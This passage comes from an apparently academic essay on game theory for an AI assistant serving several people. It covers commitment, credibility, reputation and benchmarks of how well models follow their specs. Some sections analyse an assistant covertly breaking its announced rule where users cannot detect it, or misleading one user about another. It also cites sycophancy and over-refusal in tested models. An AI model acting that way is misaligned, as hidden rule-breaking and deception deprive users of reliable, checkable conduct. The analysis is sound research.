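| Kim and colleagues | Designer, to a training procedure | None | Nothing | A cap on what any one group can gain by misreporting |

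## Does committing improve the result?

In every paper in the last table, the assistant commits to a rule from the start. Whether it does better than an assistant free to reconsider is a separate question, which can be partly answered without calculation.

### The copying argument

A planner, as noted earlier, can copy whatever policy a strategic assistant follows in equilibrium. Write $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ for the people's policies there and $\pi_A^*$ for the assistant's. Once $\pi_A^*$ is the rule, each person faces the same assistant and the same colleague as before, so the old policies are still best replies to one another. The planner may choose this rule or any other, so its best result is at least as good:

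$$\max_{g}\ \max_{\sigma\in\mathcal{E}(g)} W(g,\sigma)\ \ge\ W(\pi_A^*,\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*).$$

With commitment, the assistant's policy no longer has to be a best reply to the people's policies, and removing a constraint can't lower the maximum. This holds for any number of people and any prior. But this compares only the best result with commitment to the best result without it. People may change their policies once the assistant commits, and the designer may pick a bad rule.

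### The dial, with and without commitment

The next table compares the excess losses at the dial for two people, again calculated directly. The last column matters because the people may have several equilibria under a single rule.

| Assistant | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 1/84 ≈ 0.0119 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 |
| Committed to the strategic assistant's best policy | 1/84 ≈ 0.0119 | 1/84 ≈ 0.0119 |
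| Committed to the mean | 1/48 ≈ 0.0208 | 1/48 ≈ 0.0208 |
| Committed to the median with a vote at 1/2 | 1/48 ≈ 0.0208 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 |
| Committed to limited reports | 1/108 ≈ 0.0093 | 1/108 ≈ 0.0093 |

Limiting reports cuts the excess loss by 22 per cent compared with the best a strategic assistant can do, and a more elaborate rule might cut it further. The total loss falls much less, from 0.0952 to 0.0926, because it includes the 1/12 that no assistant can remove.

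The mean and median rules have an excess 75 per cent higher than no commitment, provided the strategic assistant and the people reach their best equilibrium. Following one person's wishes, whether the assistant picks that person in advance or by lot, has an excess of 1/12, the same as ignoring both people. So random dictatorship, which keeps everyone honest in the voting papers, has no benefit in the dial problem.

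Committing to the copied policy can do better than the copying argument guarantees, because it rules out the babbling equilibrium that a strategic assistant may end up in. Once the assistant has bound itself to act on reports, people have a reason to choose them carefully, and the copied rule leaves only one equilibrium. If person 2's reports raised one of the assistant's estimates by t on average, person 1's best reply would lower the other estimate by less than 0.3t, and person 2's reply to that would raise the first by less than 0.09t, so t must be 0. In the dial example, then, much of the benefit of commitment comes from avoiding the babbling equilibrium.

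The median rule lacks this protection, even though honesty is a dominant strategy under it. If both people always report 1/2, the median of their reports and the fixed vote stays at 1/2 even when one of them switches, so neither gains by switching. It's hard to believe that people would do this when an honest report is never worse and might be better, but it is still an equilibrium.

The size of the group matters too. With n people, the formulas from the earlier sections imply that limiting reports removes a share

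$$\frac{n}{(2n-1)^2}$$

of the strategic assistant's best excess loss. That is 22 per cent for two people, 12 per cent for three and under 3 per cent for ten. For ten people, the mean rule's excess is about three and a half times the strategic assistant's. I'd expect a designer with a large team to lose more from a carelessly chosen rule than a careful one could gain.

Not everyone shares in the gain. Once people know their own ideal points, those who want the dial below about 0.25 or above about 0.75 do better under the limited-reports rule than in the strategic assistant's best equilibrium. The half of people in between do worse, because the rule lets the other person move the dial further. Someone who wants exactly 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.022 under the rule and 0.018 without commitment.

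### Where the gain is larger

The dial is a mild case, since people in the middle have hardly any conflict with the assistant. The gain is larger when the user always wants the answer shifted the same way. In the model that Aryal and colleagues study, the learner wants the number that fits the data best and the user wants that number plus b. Suppose the learner commits to using whatever number the user asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. A user whose best-fitting number is below 1 − 2b gets exactly what they want, which costs the learner $b^2$. Users above that point all get the cap. The learner's expected loss is

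$$b^2-\tfrac43 b^3 .$$

| Gap b | Learner's loss, best equilibrium without commitment | Loss with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0 |

The committed learner gives the user what they ask for over most of the range, but it loses less from a known shift of 0.1 than from learning only whether the number is above or below 0.3. At b = 0.5 the cap is 1/2 and every user asks for at least that much, so the learner gains nothing by asking.

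*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) reports a gain of similar size in a related model, where a decision maker can run a public study before hearing cheap talk. In its main example, commitment lowers her expected loss from about 0.0243 to 0.0067, a 72 per cent reduction. Without commitment, she runs the study because it changes what the adviser is willing to reveal. With commitment, she can achieve this by capping her action, and the best study reveals nothing. For another range of the model's parameters, commitment gives no improvement.

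### One follower and several

With a single follower, committing is safe for the leader. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, convert a two-player game into one where a leader commits to a strategy and the other player always chooses a best reply. They prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the original game. This also holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation.

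This result is stronger than the copying argument because it also covers the leader's worst case. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) restate it as an interval in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. The leader's possible payoffs range from a lowest value, which it can guarantee, to a highest value, and the two are equal in nondegenerate games.

Conitzer's game from the first section shows why. When the leader plays Down exactly half the time, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 0.5 or 2.5 depending on which the column player chooses. Playing Down slightly more often makes the column player strictly prefer the reply the leader wants, and the leader can make the payoff it gives up as small as it likes. Leonardos and Melolidakis also prove that if the best commitment in a non-degenerate game is a pure strategy,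 it already forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best reply. In those games, a leader therefore gains from commitment only by randomising. The two researchers also identify when, in games where each player has two actions, the follower ends up worse off than at any Nash equilibrium.

This theorem doesn't cover an assistant with several users. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The following example, which isn't theirs, shows how the conclusions can fail.

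Two colleagues each decide whether to put their notes in a shared folder. At the same moment, the assistant decides whether to build one joint index or a separate one for each person, and its payoff is the sum of theirs. Each person's payoff is:

| | Joint index, colleague shares | Joint index, colleague doesn't | Separate indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Don't share | 1 | 1 | 2 |

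Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for both people to share and the assistant to build the joint index, for a total of 8. If neither shared, the assistant would do better to build separate indexes, which give a total of 4 instead of 2. But then each person would do better to share.

If the assistant now copies its own equilibrium strategy and commits to the joint index, both people sharing is still an equilibrium, as the copying argument requires. But neither person sharing also becomes an equilibrium, with a total of 2, because someone who shares alone gets 0 instead of 1. Before the assistant committed, its readiness to switch ruled this equilibrium out.

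The assistant can protect itself by committing to separate indexes. Sharing is then a dominant strategy, and the total is 6. If the assistant instead commits to choosing separate indexes with probability slightly above one half, sharing is still dominant and the total is just under 7. At exactly one half, not sharing is an equilibrium again. The assistant can therefore guarantee any total below 7, but not 7 itself, whereas without commitment it would have had 8.

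Two definitions describe what a leader can expect here. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, call a leader's problem optimistic if the followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, and pessimistic if they play the one that is worst. The optimistic problem is the planner's two-level problem, and the value of the pessimistic one is

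$$\sup_g\ \min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{E}(g)}W(g,\sigma).$$

The formula uses a supremum instead of a maximum because, as with the indexes, there may be no best commitment, only better and better ones. The two values are the ends of the range the leader faces if it knows nothing about how followers settle on an equilibrium, which is 7 to 8 in the example. Coniglio and colleagues don't assume that followers would agree to help or hurt the leader. The copying argument applies only if the leader is an optimist.

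The best pessimistic commitment is also much harder to compute than the best optimistic one. If the followers don't randomise, the optimistic problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the pessimistic problem is NP-hard with only two followers. Marchesi, Coniglio and Gatti, in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, found a class of games in which both problems are easy. In these games, every player chooses from the same shared resources, and a resource's cost rises as more players use it. Letting followers randomise can widen the range between the optimistic and pessimistic values but can't narrow it, according to the ordering of the values in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

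### Keeping some discretion

Even one follower can cause trouble if that person has private information and the leader's rule has to leave them indifferent. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) gives the example of an audit company that scores a bank between 0 and 1. The company's payoff is the score if the bank has high standards and one minus the score if it doesn't. The bank knows its own standards, and its payoff is the square root of the score, so it always prefers a higher score and dislikes risk.

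Suppose 40 per cent of banks have high standards. A company that knows nothing about a particular bank does best to score it 0, for an average payoff of 0.6. Under the best committed rule, a bank that reports high standards gets a score of 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, while a bank that reports low standards always gets 1/9. Either report is worth 1/3 to the bank, so a bank with low standards loses nothing by claiming high ones. The company averages 0.667 if banks are honest, but 0.533 if they all claim high standards, which is less than the 0.6 it gets without asking.

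The small adjustment that worked for Conitzer's leader doesn't help here. Both kinds of bank have the same tastes, so a change that tempts one kind to report low standards also tempts the other. Iakovlev shows that this holds throughout his model, where the informed person's payoff depends only on the decision. Full commitment gives the best result if the person cooperates, but it never guarantees more than the decision maker could get without communication.

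His remedy is to commit only partly. The announced plan binds with probability χ, and otherwise the decision maker is free to respond to the message as seems best. In his example, χ = 1/2, a person of high or low type wants the highest action possible, and the plan answers "low" with 0 and "high" with 1. If both messages are used, they must be equally attractive, so the free decision maker has to answer "low" with 1 and "high" with 0. Those answers are reasonable only if everyone states the opposite of their type, so in the only equilibrium where both messages are used, the free decision maker learns the person's type.

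The drawback is that the plan does exactly the wrong thing whenever it binds. Iakovlev shows that, under some further conditions, the plan with the best guarantee uses only two messages and binds most of the time but not always. His result also assumes away the equilibria in which everyone sends the same message. I don't think it transfers to the dial, because people there want different settings and the limited-reports rule already has a single equilibrium. It would matter more for an assistant whose users all want the same thing, such as priority in a queue.

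### When commitment is worth nothing

A commitment improves the result only by changing what people do. If people would behave the same way under every rule, the best rule is the best reply to that behaviour, which a strategic assistant would choose anyway. In the costly demonstrations that Fickinger and colleagues study, people do behave the same way under every rule if β is large enough and each person has a single favourite. If someone has two equally good favourites, the rule may still affect which one they choose, so commitment could still help.

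When the players share a payoff, as in the one-person game, the only benefit of committing is that it can help the assistant avoid a worse equilibrium, such as the reversed code. Committing has no benefit in two-player zero-sum games, because the value of the game is the same whether or not one side commits. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this result extends to a somewhat wider class of competitive games but fails for several similar-looking ones.

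Hard evidence, meaning proof that a person can withhold but not fake, can also make commitment unnecessary. Suppose each person at the dial can either prove their ideal point or stay silent, and a strategic assistant assumes that anyone silent wants 1/2. A person who wants 0.8 expects the dial at 0.65 if they prove it and at 0.5 if they don't, so they prove it. The same reasoning applies to everyone except a person who wants exactly 1/2, who is indifferent. The assistant therefore learns both ideal points and sets the dial to their mean, with no excess loss.

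No other assumption about silence would hold. For example, if the assistant took silence to mean 0.8, only people between 0.6 and 0.8 would prefer to stay silent, and their average is below 0.8. So evidence removes the babbling equilibrium as well. The planner's result of 1/108 relies on unverifiable reports, and an assistant that can check what people want is better off than one that can only commit to a rule.

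Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, lists several earlier results of this kind about evidence, and then shows how they can fail. He builds a game with two types of person, of whom only type 2 has a document proving their type. Taking 0.25 for the free number in his example and a 40 per cent chance of type 1, the payoffs are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of type 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
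| Person of type 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Decision maker, facing type 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Decision maker, facing type 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |

Without commitment, the decision maker would respond to the document with action 1, so people of type 2 hide it. She then takes action 2 for everybody and averages 1.45. With commitment, she can promise action 2 to anyone who shows the document, while everyone else gets action 3 with probability 3/4 and action 1 with probability 1/4. Type 2 expects a payoff of 0.75 either way, so is certain to show the document only if ties break in her favour, in which case she averages 1.55. An earlier theorem by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman excludes such cases by assuming that types differ only in whether they like or dislike the same thing, whereas the two types here differ in how much they mind a risk.

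Hancart's general condition for commitment to have no value is what he calls stable preferred strategies. Write α for the leader's mechanism, C(α) for the behaviour that is possible under it, v(α, σ) for the leader's payoff when people behave according to σ, and V* for the best payoff the leader can reach, at the mechanism α*. The condition is that for every α close enough to α*,

$$\text{some }\sigma\in C(\alpha)\ \text{ satisfies }\ v(\alpha^*,\sigma)=V^*.$$

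In words, after any small change to the rule, some behaviour that would have been ideal under the original rule is still possible. The argument is simplest when the same σ survives every small change. If α* weren't the leader's best reply to σ, the leader could move slightly towards a better reply, people could keep playing σ, and the payoff would rise above V*, which contradicts the choice of α*. So α* is a best reply, and the leader didn't need to commit to it. When different behaviours survive at different nearby rules, Hancart needs a fixed-point theorem to find one that works.

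Conitzer's game and the document game both fail the condition, because the best commitment in each is exactly at a tie. In the document game, if the decision maker lowers the chance of action 1 a little, people of type 2 hide their documents and her payoff drops abruptly. Hancart proves that when the person has finitely many strategies, the condition holds if there is no such drop. With infinitely many strategies, the condition can fail even without a drop. For the user with a gap of 0.1, for example, small changes to the cap change the loss only slightly, yet commitment removes 72 per cent of the loss.

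The theorem also needs C(α) to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible behaviours is also possible. A single person's best replies meet this condition, and so do correlated equilibria among several people, because the mediator can toss a coin between two of them. Nash equilibria generally don't. Under the joint index, both people sharing is an equilibrium and so is neither sharing, but each sharing with probability one half is not, because both would then strictly prefer to share.

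The people at the dial play a Bayes–Nash equilibrium among themselves, so Hancart's condition doesn't settle their case unless the assistant can also send private recommendations. That ability may also increase what the assistant gains from committing. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) notes that a leader with two or more followers can sometimes do strictly better by committing to a joint plan that includes a recommendation for each follower than by committing to its own strategy alone.

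## Can an assistant be held to its rule?

Suppose the assistant has announced the limited-reports rule and both colleagues report 0.6, within the limits of 1/3 and 2/3. As with the honest version of the mean rule, the dial goes to 0.7 although the assistant knows that both want 0.6. An assistant that cares only about these two people would rather break the rule.

The average gain from breaking the rule comes from direct calculation, like the other figures for the dial. Anyone who reports a number inside the limits reveals their ideal point, and the best estimate of the ideal point of someone who reports 2/3 is 5/6. If the assistant set the dial to the mean of the revealed and estimated ideal points while people still expected the rule, the excess loss would fall by a third, from 1/108 to 1/162. Once people realized this, they would be dealing with a strategic assistant, and the excess loss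 would be at least 1/84.

### Breaks that nobody can see

If the assistant sets the dial to 0.6, each colleague knows the setting and their own report. Under the rule, the setting is the sum of the two reports minus 1/2, so each concludes that the other reported 0.5. Neither has reason to suspect that the assistant broke the rule.

In their theory of auctions, Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the organiser gains nothing from breaking its rules in ways that the participants can't detect. For example, a second-price auction with bids of 100 and 60 should charge the winner 60, but the seller can invent a rival bid of 95 and charge 95. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (2022) points out that a first-price auction prevents this, because the winner pays their own bid, which they know. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises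 the main theorem as a trilemma, in which an optimal auction can't be static (everyone bids once, at the same time), strategyproof and credible all at once. The first-price auction is the only credible static format, and the ascending auction is the only credible strategyproof one.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), sellers who could overcharge the winner without detection often did so, though they typically didn't raise as much revenue as they could have.

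The same test shows which rules for the dial an assistant can be held to. Suppose each person sees only the dial and their own report, and notices that the assistant has broken its rule if no report by the other person could have led to that setting under the rule.

| Rule | Excess loss if kept | Excess loss if broken once, by surprise | Share of the gain that nobody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
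| Mean of reports | 1/48 | 1/384 | 98% |
| Limited reports | 1/108 | 1/162 | 67% |
| Median with a vote at 1/2 | 1/48 | 0 | none |
| Strategic assistant's best policy | 1/84 | 1/84 | no gain to be had |

The median rule is credible. Someone who reports 0.6 knows that the dial must end up between 1/2 and 0.6, whatever the other person reports. If the other person reports 0.9, the assistant would like to move the dial from 0.6 to 0.75, but the first person would notice immediately. If the two reports lie on opposite sides of 1/2, then 1/2 is the only setting both people would accept as honest. The median rule loses more than the limited-reports rule, but the two people don't need to compare reports to check that the assistant follows it.

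The last row needs no enforcement because a strategic assistant in equilibrium, by definition, cannot gain by departing from its rule. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) calls this kind of reliability endogenous credibility, and distinguishes an auctioneer who has it, who could change the rules but finds it best not to, from one who cannot change them.

An assistant could make the other rules checkable by publishing both reports after each setting. This does no harm if people's wishes vary independently from day to day. But if one colleague always likes the room warm, the other will learn this from the published reports, which undermines honest reporting under the limited-reports rule. The assistant could avoid this by using cryptography to prove that its setting follows from sealed reports without revealing them. Auction designers already have such schemes, but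 they suit a formula that adds two numbers much better than a language model that reads instructions.

Credibility also depends on which kinds of cheating the analyst considers. The seller in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) manipulates the timing and the reserve price during the auction. An assistant that talks to people one at a time could do something similar, for instance by telling one colleague something false about another before asking for a report.

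### Reputation

People who use an assistant every day can punish it for breaking its rule by no longer trusting it. Suppose the colleagues compare reports, so they notice every break, and after the first one they permanently treat the assistant as strategic. The temptation to break the rule is strongest when both reports are just under 2/3. The rule then sets the dial near 5/6, and breaking it reduces the two people's combined loss by 1/18. But without the rule, their combined loss is 1/378 higher every day from then on, even if they settle on the best equilibrium without commitment. The assistant therefore keeps to its rule if it gives each day's losses at least 21/22 (about 95 per cent) of the weight of the day before. If people respond to a break by telling it nothing useful, 3/7 is enough. An assistant that will serve the same office for years should meet both thresholds.

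Reputation does much less to prevent breaks that nobody sees. If an assistant departs from the limited-reports rule only when neither person could notice, someone who always wants 0.6 would find the dial at 0.567 on average instead of 0.6. Even if they knew exactly what average to expect, they would need fifty settings or more to tell the difference from chance.

### Limiting what the assistant learns

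Economists have also studied designers who can bind themselves to some decisions and not others. Bester and Strausz (2001) showed that a designer dealing with one person can still simply ask for the person's type, and that an honest answer is among the person's best answers. But the person may have to give a different answer some of the time, so that the designer never learns the truth for certain.

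The mechanism Doval and Skreta propose does this blurring for the person. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, their result means that an analyst only needs to consider mechanisms whose output encodes what the designer will believe about the person's type.

A simple program could collect the two reports about the dial, apply the limited-reports rule and show the assistant only the resulting 0.7. The assistant then can't tell, for example, whether both people reported 0.6 or one reported 0.53 and the other, who may want anything up to 1, reported the maximum. Its best estimate of the mean ideal point is 0.67, so it would want to move the dial by 0.03 instead of 0.1. Averaged over all pairs of reports, hiding them reduces the gain from breaking the rule by more than a third.

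### What binds an AI system

Software seems easier to hold to a rule than a person is. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, interpret commitment as fixing the weights of a particular version of a language model and deploying it. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that together determine how the model responds to any input.

Frozen weights fix an assistant's policy, but that policy may not be the announced one. At any time, the operator can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions included in the assistant's input. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan cites an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, after which Grok made frequent antisemitic comments. He suggests that developers use signed attestations from the hardware, which would let outsiders check that the prompt in use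 matches the published one.

Developers also replace their models. If they train each new version on what people did with the last one, the assistant is committed to its rule between updates but strategic from one version to the next. Each version can then learn to discount the exaggeration in the previous version's data, which restarts the cycle of exaggeration and correction that a strategic assistant faces. OpenAI had a milder problem with feedback in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals.

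A published rule gives people something to hold the developer to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and tells them to follow a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* places instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in that chain, and when instructions conflict, the higher authority prevails. The rule covers whose wishes count, but it ranks people instead of adding up their payoffs. The *Model Spec* is dated 27 October 2025 and OpenAI revises it, so anyone who relies on it is relying on one version.

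Outside enforcement is weak. An enforcer must be able to establish that the assistant broke its rule, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists, as a standard obstacle to delegation, cases where those involved can see what happened but a court or regulator can't verify it. Chan reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their model specifications to the EU's AI Office. They probably also have to document how far their models comply, but only for behaviour linked to systemic risks. How an assistant divides a shared dial between two colleagues is unlikely to qualify. Chan also worries that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to write vaguer rules, which would be easier to keep but less useful.

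### How well current assistants follow written rules

OpenAI has tested its own models against its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and two later models scored 84 and 87 per cent. The conversations are everyday ones that don't try to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

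Ahmed and colleagues, who are outside researchers, tested whether each company's model follows the company's rules when that same model is the judge. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, OpenAI 76 and Google 64, though newer models have since replaced all those tested. In one case, OpenAI's rules told models to respond to an emergency with generic advice and a disclaimer, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. If the judges read the wording correctly, those models broke the rule for the user's benefit, much as the assistant at the dial has reason to do.

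Written rules are also open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's rules, and any two agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. All five OpenAI models failed together in 9.7 per cent of the cases where their answers differed most, and in 0.7 per cent of those where they differed least. The researchers trace many of these joint failures to contradictions in the rules. A person at the dial can work out a best report because the rule is a formula, but nobody can do that exactly when expert readers interpret the rule differently.

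Other tests check whose instruction a model follows when two conflict. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios. On average, the models followed the operator's instructions over the user's in 84.6 per cent of cases, and the user's over instructions hidden in tool results in 69.6 per cent. Overall scores varied widely between models, from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers eight models and finds that some favour the operator, some favour the user and some ignore the distinction. It tests only low-stakes conflicts over formatting and style.

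*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an assistant with several principals. The researchers gave 26 models simulated colleagues with job titles and levels of authority, and explicit rules about whose requests take priority and who may see what. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out requests correctly 94.2 per cent of the time when they were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent. In a separate test, some users tried to obtain confidential information, for example by falsely claiming authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 per cent in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but it served users who were entitled to the information only about 60 per cent as well as it should have.

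In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off in 13 models that negotiate for one person against another. Nine did harm in fewer than 20 per cent of trials, but three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for their users.

None of these tests isolates the temptation in the dial case, where a model breaks a rule for dividing something between people because it has worked out that they would all be better off. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with explicit policies and leave the weighing of preferences to future work.

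Occasional lapses do little damage if they happen at random. Suppose the assistant follows the limited-reports rule nine times in ten and otherwise takes the plain mean of the reports. Someone who wants 0.6 then does best to report 0.603. With three lapses in ten, the best report is 0.61. The incentive to exaggerate grows gradually as lapses become more common, so a compliance rate in the high eighties would be good enough for the dial.

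Designers should worry more about lapses that people can trigger than about those they can't. If an assistant gives way to whoever insists longest, people will insist, and the dial will end up following one person's wishes, which is no better on average than ignoring both people's. In the long conversations, privacy scores fell because simulated users got past the rule by persisting. A single compliance figure doesn't separate the two kinds of lapse.

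### When the people commit

An assistant that learns from a lot of behaviour might be better described as a follower. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who commit to a way of engaging with a recommendation system, which then makes its best reply. The system aims to maximise the time people spend on what it shows them rather than to benefit them, and people tend to spend longest on tempting items that aren't the ones they value most.

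Suppose a user would spend ten minutes on a tempting item and four on the item they actually prefer. To get the preferred item recommended, they must accept the tempting one less than 40 per cent of the time, and they lose something now with each refusal. Shirali proves that users can steer the system only if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise they end up serving its goal, even though they lead. The horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only expresses dislike, shortens it considerably.

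One objection to this model is that each leader in it represents everyone with the same interests, so a single user's refusals would hardly change what the system has learned about the group. Shirali argues that the system has learned users' strategies because it has so much data, but having that much data also makes each user's commitment matter less.

At the dial, leadership by the people would work remarkably well. Suppose each person could commit, before knowing what they will want on a given day, to a way of turning ideal points into reports, and the assistant knew what they had chosen. It would set the dial to the mean of its two estimates. Write $m_1$ for its estimate of person 1's ideal point, which varies with the report. Person 1's expected loss is then

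$$\frac1{12}-\frac34\,\mathrm{Var}(m_1)+\frac14\,\mathrm{Var}(m_2).$$

The more person 1 reveals, the larger $\mathrm{Var}(m_1)$ and the smaller the loss, whatever person 2 does. Both people would therefore commit to complete honesty, and the excess loss would be zero, which no rule for the assistant achieves in the examples so far. But now the people are tempted to break their commitment. Someone who wants 0.6 on a given day would rather report 0.7. A device that reports for them, such as a sensor they can't adjust, would remove the choice.

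### Several designers at once

Commitment is more complicated when several parties commit. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) studies organisations that each write a rule for their own members while competing with one another. If two teams' assistants compete for the same meeting room, whether members of one team should report honestly may depend on how the other team's assistant uses the reports it receives. A small change in one team's rule can then make honest reporting a mistake for members of the other team. For this reason, an example in Myerson (1982) has no equilibrium among the designers of the rules.

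Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if each designer may use any rule under which members expect to gain at most some small amount ε by lying. He also proves that an exact equilibrium exists in a special kind of contest between teams of one. But his designers each have their own agents, and it is a different problem when several people each write a contract for one shared assistant, which economists call common agency.

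Collina and colleagues study several AI providers that each commit to a way of conversing with a single user, who then responds as well as she can. No provider needs to share her goals. They assume instead that some weighted combination of the providers' payoffs, $U_1,\dots,U_k$, comes close to hers:

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u_A(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and state } y.$$

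Their example is a doctor who consults medical models, each biased towards one manufacturer's drugs. If every relevant manufacturer has a model, the biases cancel out in the average. Under this assumption they prove three things about every Nash equilibrium among the providers:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, she learns that action anyway.
- A user who simply reports her current estimates and chooses with some random error does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could teach her roughly what each action is worth.
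- A user who tests every provider and then deals only with the best one does nearly as well too, with no further assumption about what anyone knows.

The evidence for the main assumption comes from simulated preferences. A mixture of up to 100 slightly different versions of a model matched a target set of ethical judgements much better than any single version did. But language models produced both the versions and the target.

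In the last result, competition seems to substitute for enforcement because a provider with a bad rule loses the user, but this works only if each provider keeps the same rule after she has chosen. A provider that updates its model after she signs a contract is in the same position as the assistant that knows both colleagues want 0.6.

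## What people must know, and how they actually respond

The models so far assume that people choose the report that serves them best. To do so, people must know how the assistant uses reports and often what others will report. The models differ in how much people must know, and experiments give some idea of how well people manage this in practice.

### What each kind of assistant asks of people

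The median rule requires people to know the least. A person who knows the rule can see that honesty is a dominant strategy, and someone who can't follow the argument can trust it. But people don't always follow dominant strategies. Bidders in laboratory second-price auctions often bid above their value, even though honesty is dominant there too.

A dominant strategy need not be honest, though. Li and colleagues consider players who want to push the result as far as possible in one direction, rather than toward an ideal point. Under the mean rule, someone who always wants the room warmer does best by reporting 1 whatever the others report, and can work this out alone.

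People with ideal points need more knowledge under the mean rule. In the Bayesian game that Li and colleagues analyse, each player knows their own target, the rule and the distribution from which the others' targets are drawn, and knows that the others know this too. To choose a best reply, a player needs only one number about the others, the average report to expect from them. But to work out that number in advance, the player needs the distribution and has to trust that the others are also choosing their best reports.

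People who know exactly what each other wants can still fail to coordinate their reports. If both colleagues want the dial at 0.6 and both know it, any two reports that average 0.6 form an equilibrium, including 0.2 and 1. But if each expects the other to report 0.2, both report 1 and the dial goes to 1.

People using a strategic assistant also have to predict how it will interpret their reports. In its best equilibrium with two people, for example, it interprets the top report as about 0.79. A committed assistant could publish this interpretation as part of its rule, but users of a strategic assistant have to infer it from experience or from the theory.

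| Assistant | What a person must know besides their own wishes |
|---|---|
| Committed to the median | The rule, or only that honesty is never worse |
| Committed to the mean or to limited reports | The rule, and the average report to expect from others |
| Strategic | How it reads each report, and its average estimate of the others |
| Follower of its users, as in Shirali's model | How common each type of user is, and how the other types behave |

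For the last row, Shirali assumes that the mix of user types is common knowledge. Each type also has to take the others' behaviour into account, because the algorithm uses that behaviour to guess a user's type.

### Expecting the wrong reports

Suppose each person expects the other's report to average 0.6, when the equilibrium average is 0.5. As before, the figures come from direct calculation.

Under the mean rule, people who expect others to push the dial up report lower numbers to compensate. Their best report becomes 2θ − 0.6 instead of 2θ − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, so the average report falls to 0.45, further from what everybody expected. With ideal points of 0.2 and 0.6, the dial goes to 0.30 instead of 0.35.

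Under the limited-reports rule, the best report is θ − 0.1, clamped between 1/3 and 2/3. The same pair gets 0.33 instead of 0.43. Under the median rule, nobody changes their report and the dial stays at 0.50.

If t is the error in the expected average, it adds $t^2/2$ to the excess loss of the mean rule and $10t^2/9$ to that of the limited-reports rule. For t = 0.1:

| Assistant | Excess loss, right expectation | Excess loss, wrong expectation |
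|---|---|---|
| Mean of reports | 0.0208 | 0.0258 |
| Median with a vote at 1/2 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Limited reports, $r_1+r_2-1/2$ | 0.0093 | 0.0204 |
| Limited reports, as the mean of numbers from 1/6 to 5/6 | 0.0093 | 0.0120 |
| Strategic, best equilibrium | 0.0119 | 0.0142 |

With the strategic assistant, people are mistaken about its estimate of the other person. They expect that estimate to average 0.6, and the assistant doesn't know they are mistaken.

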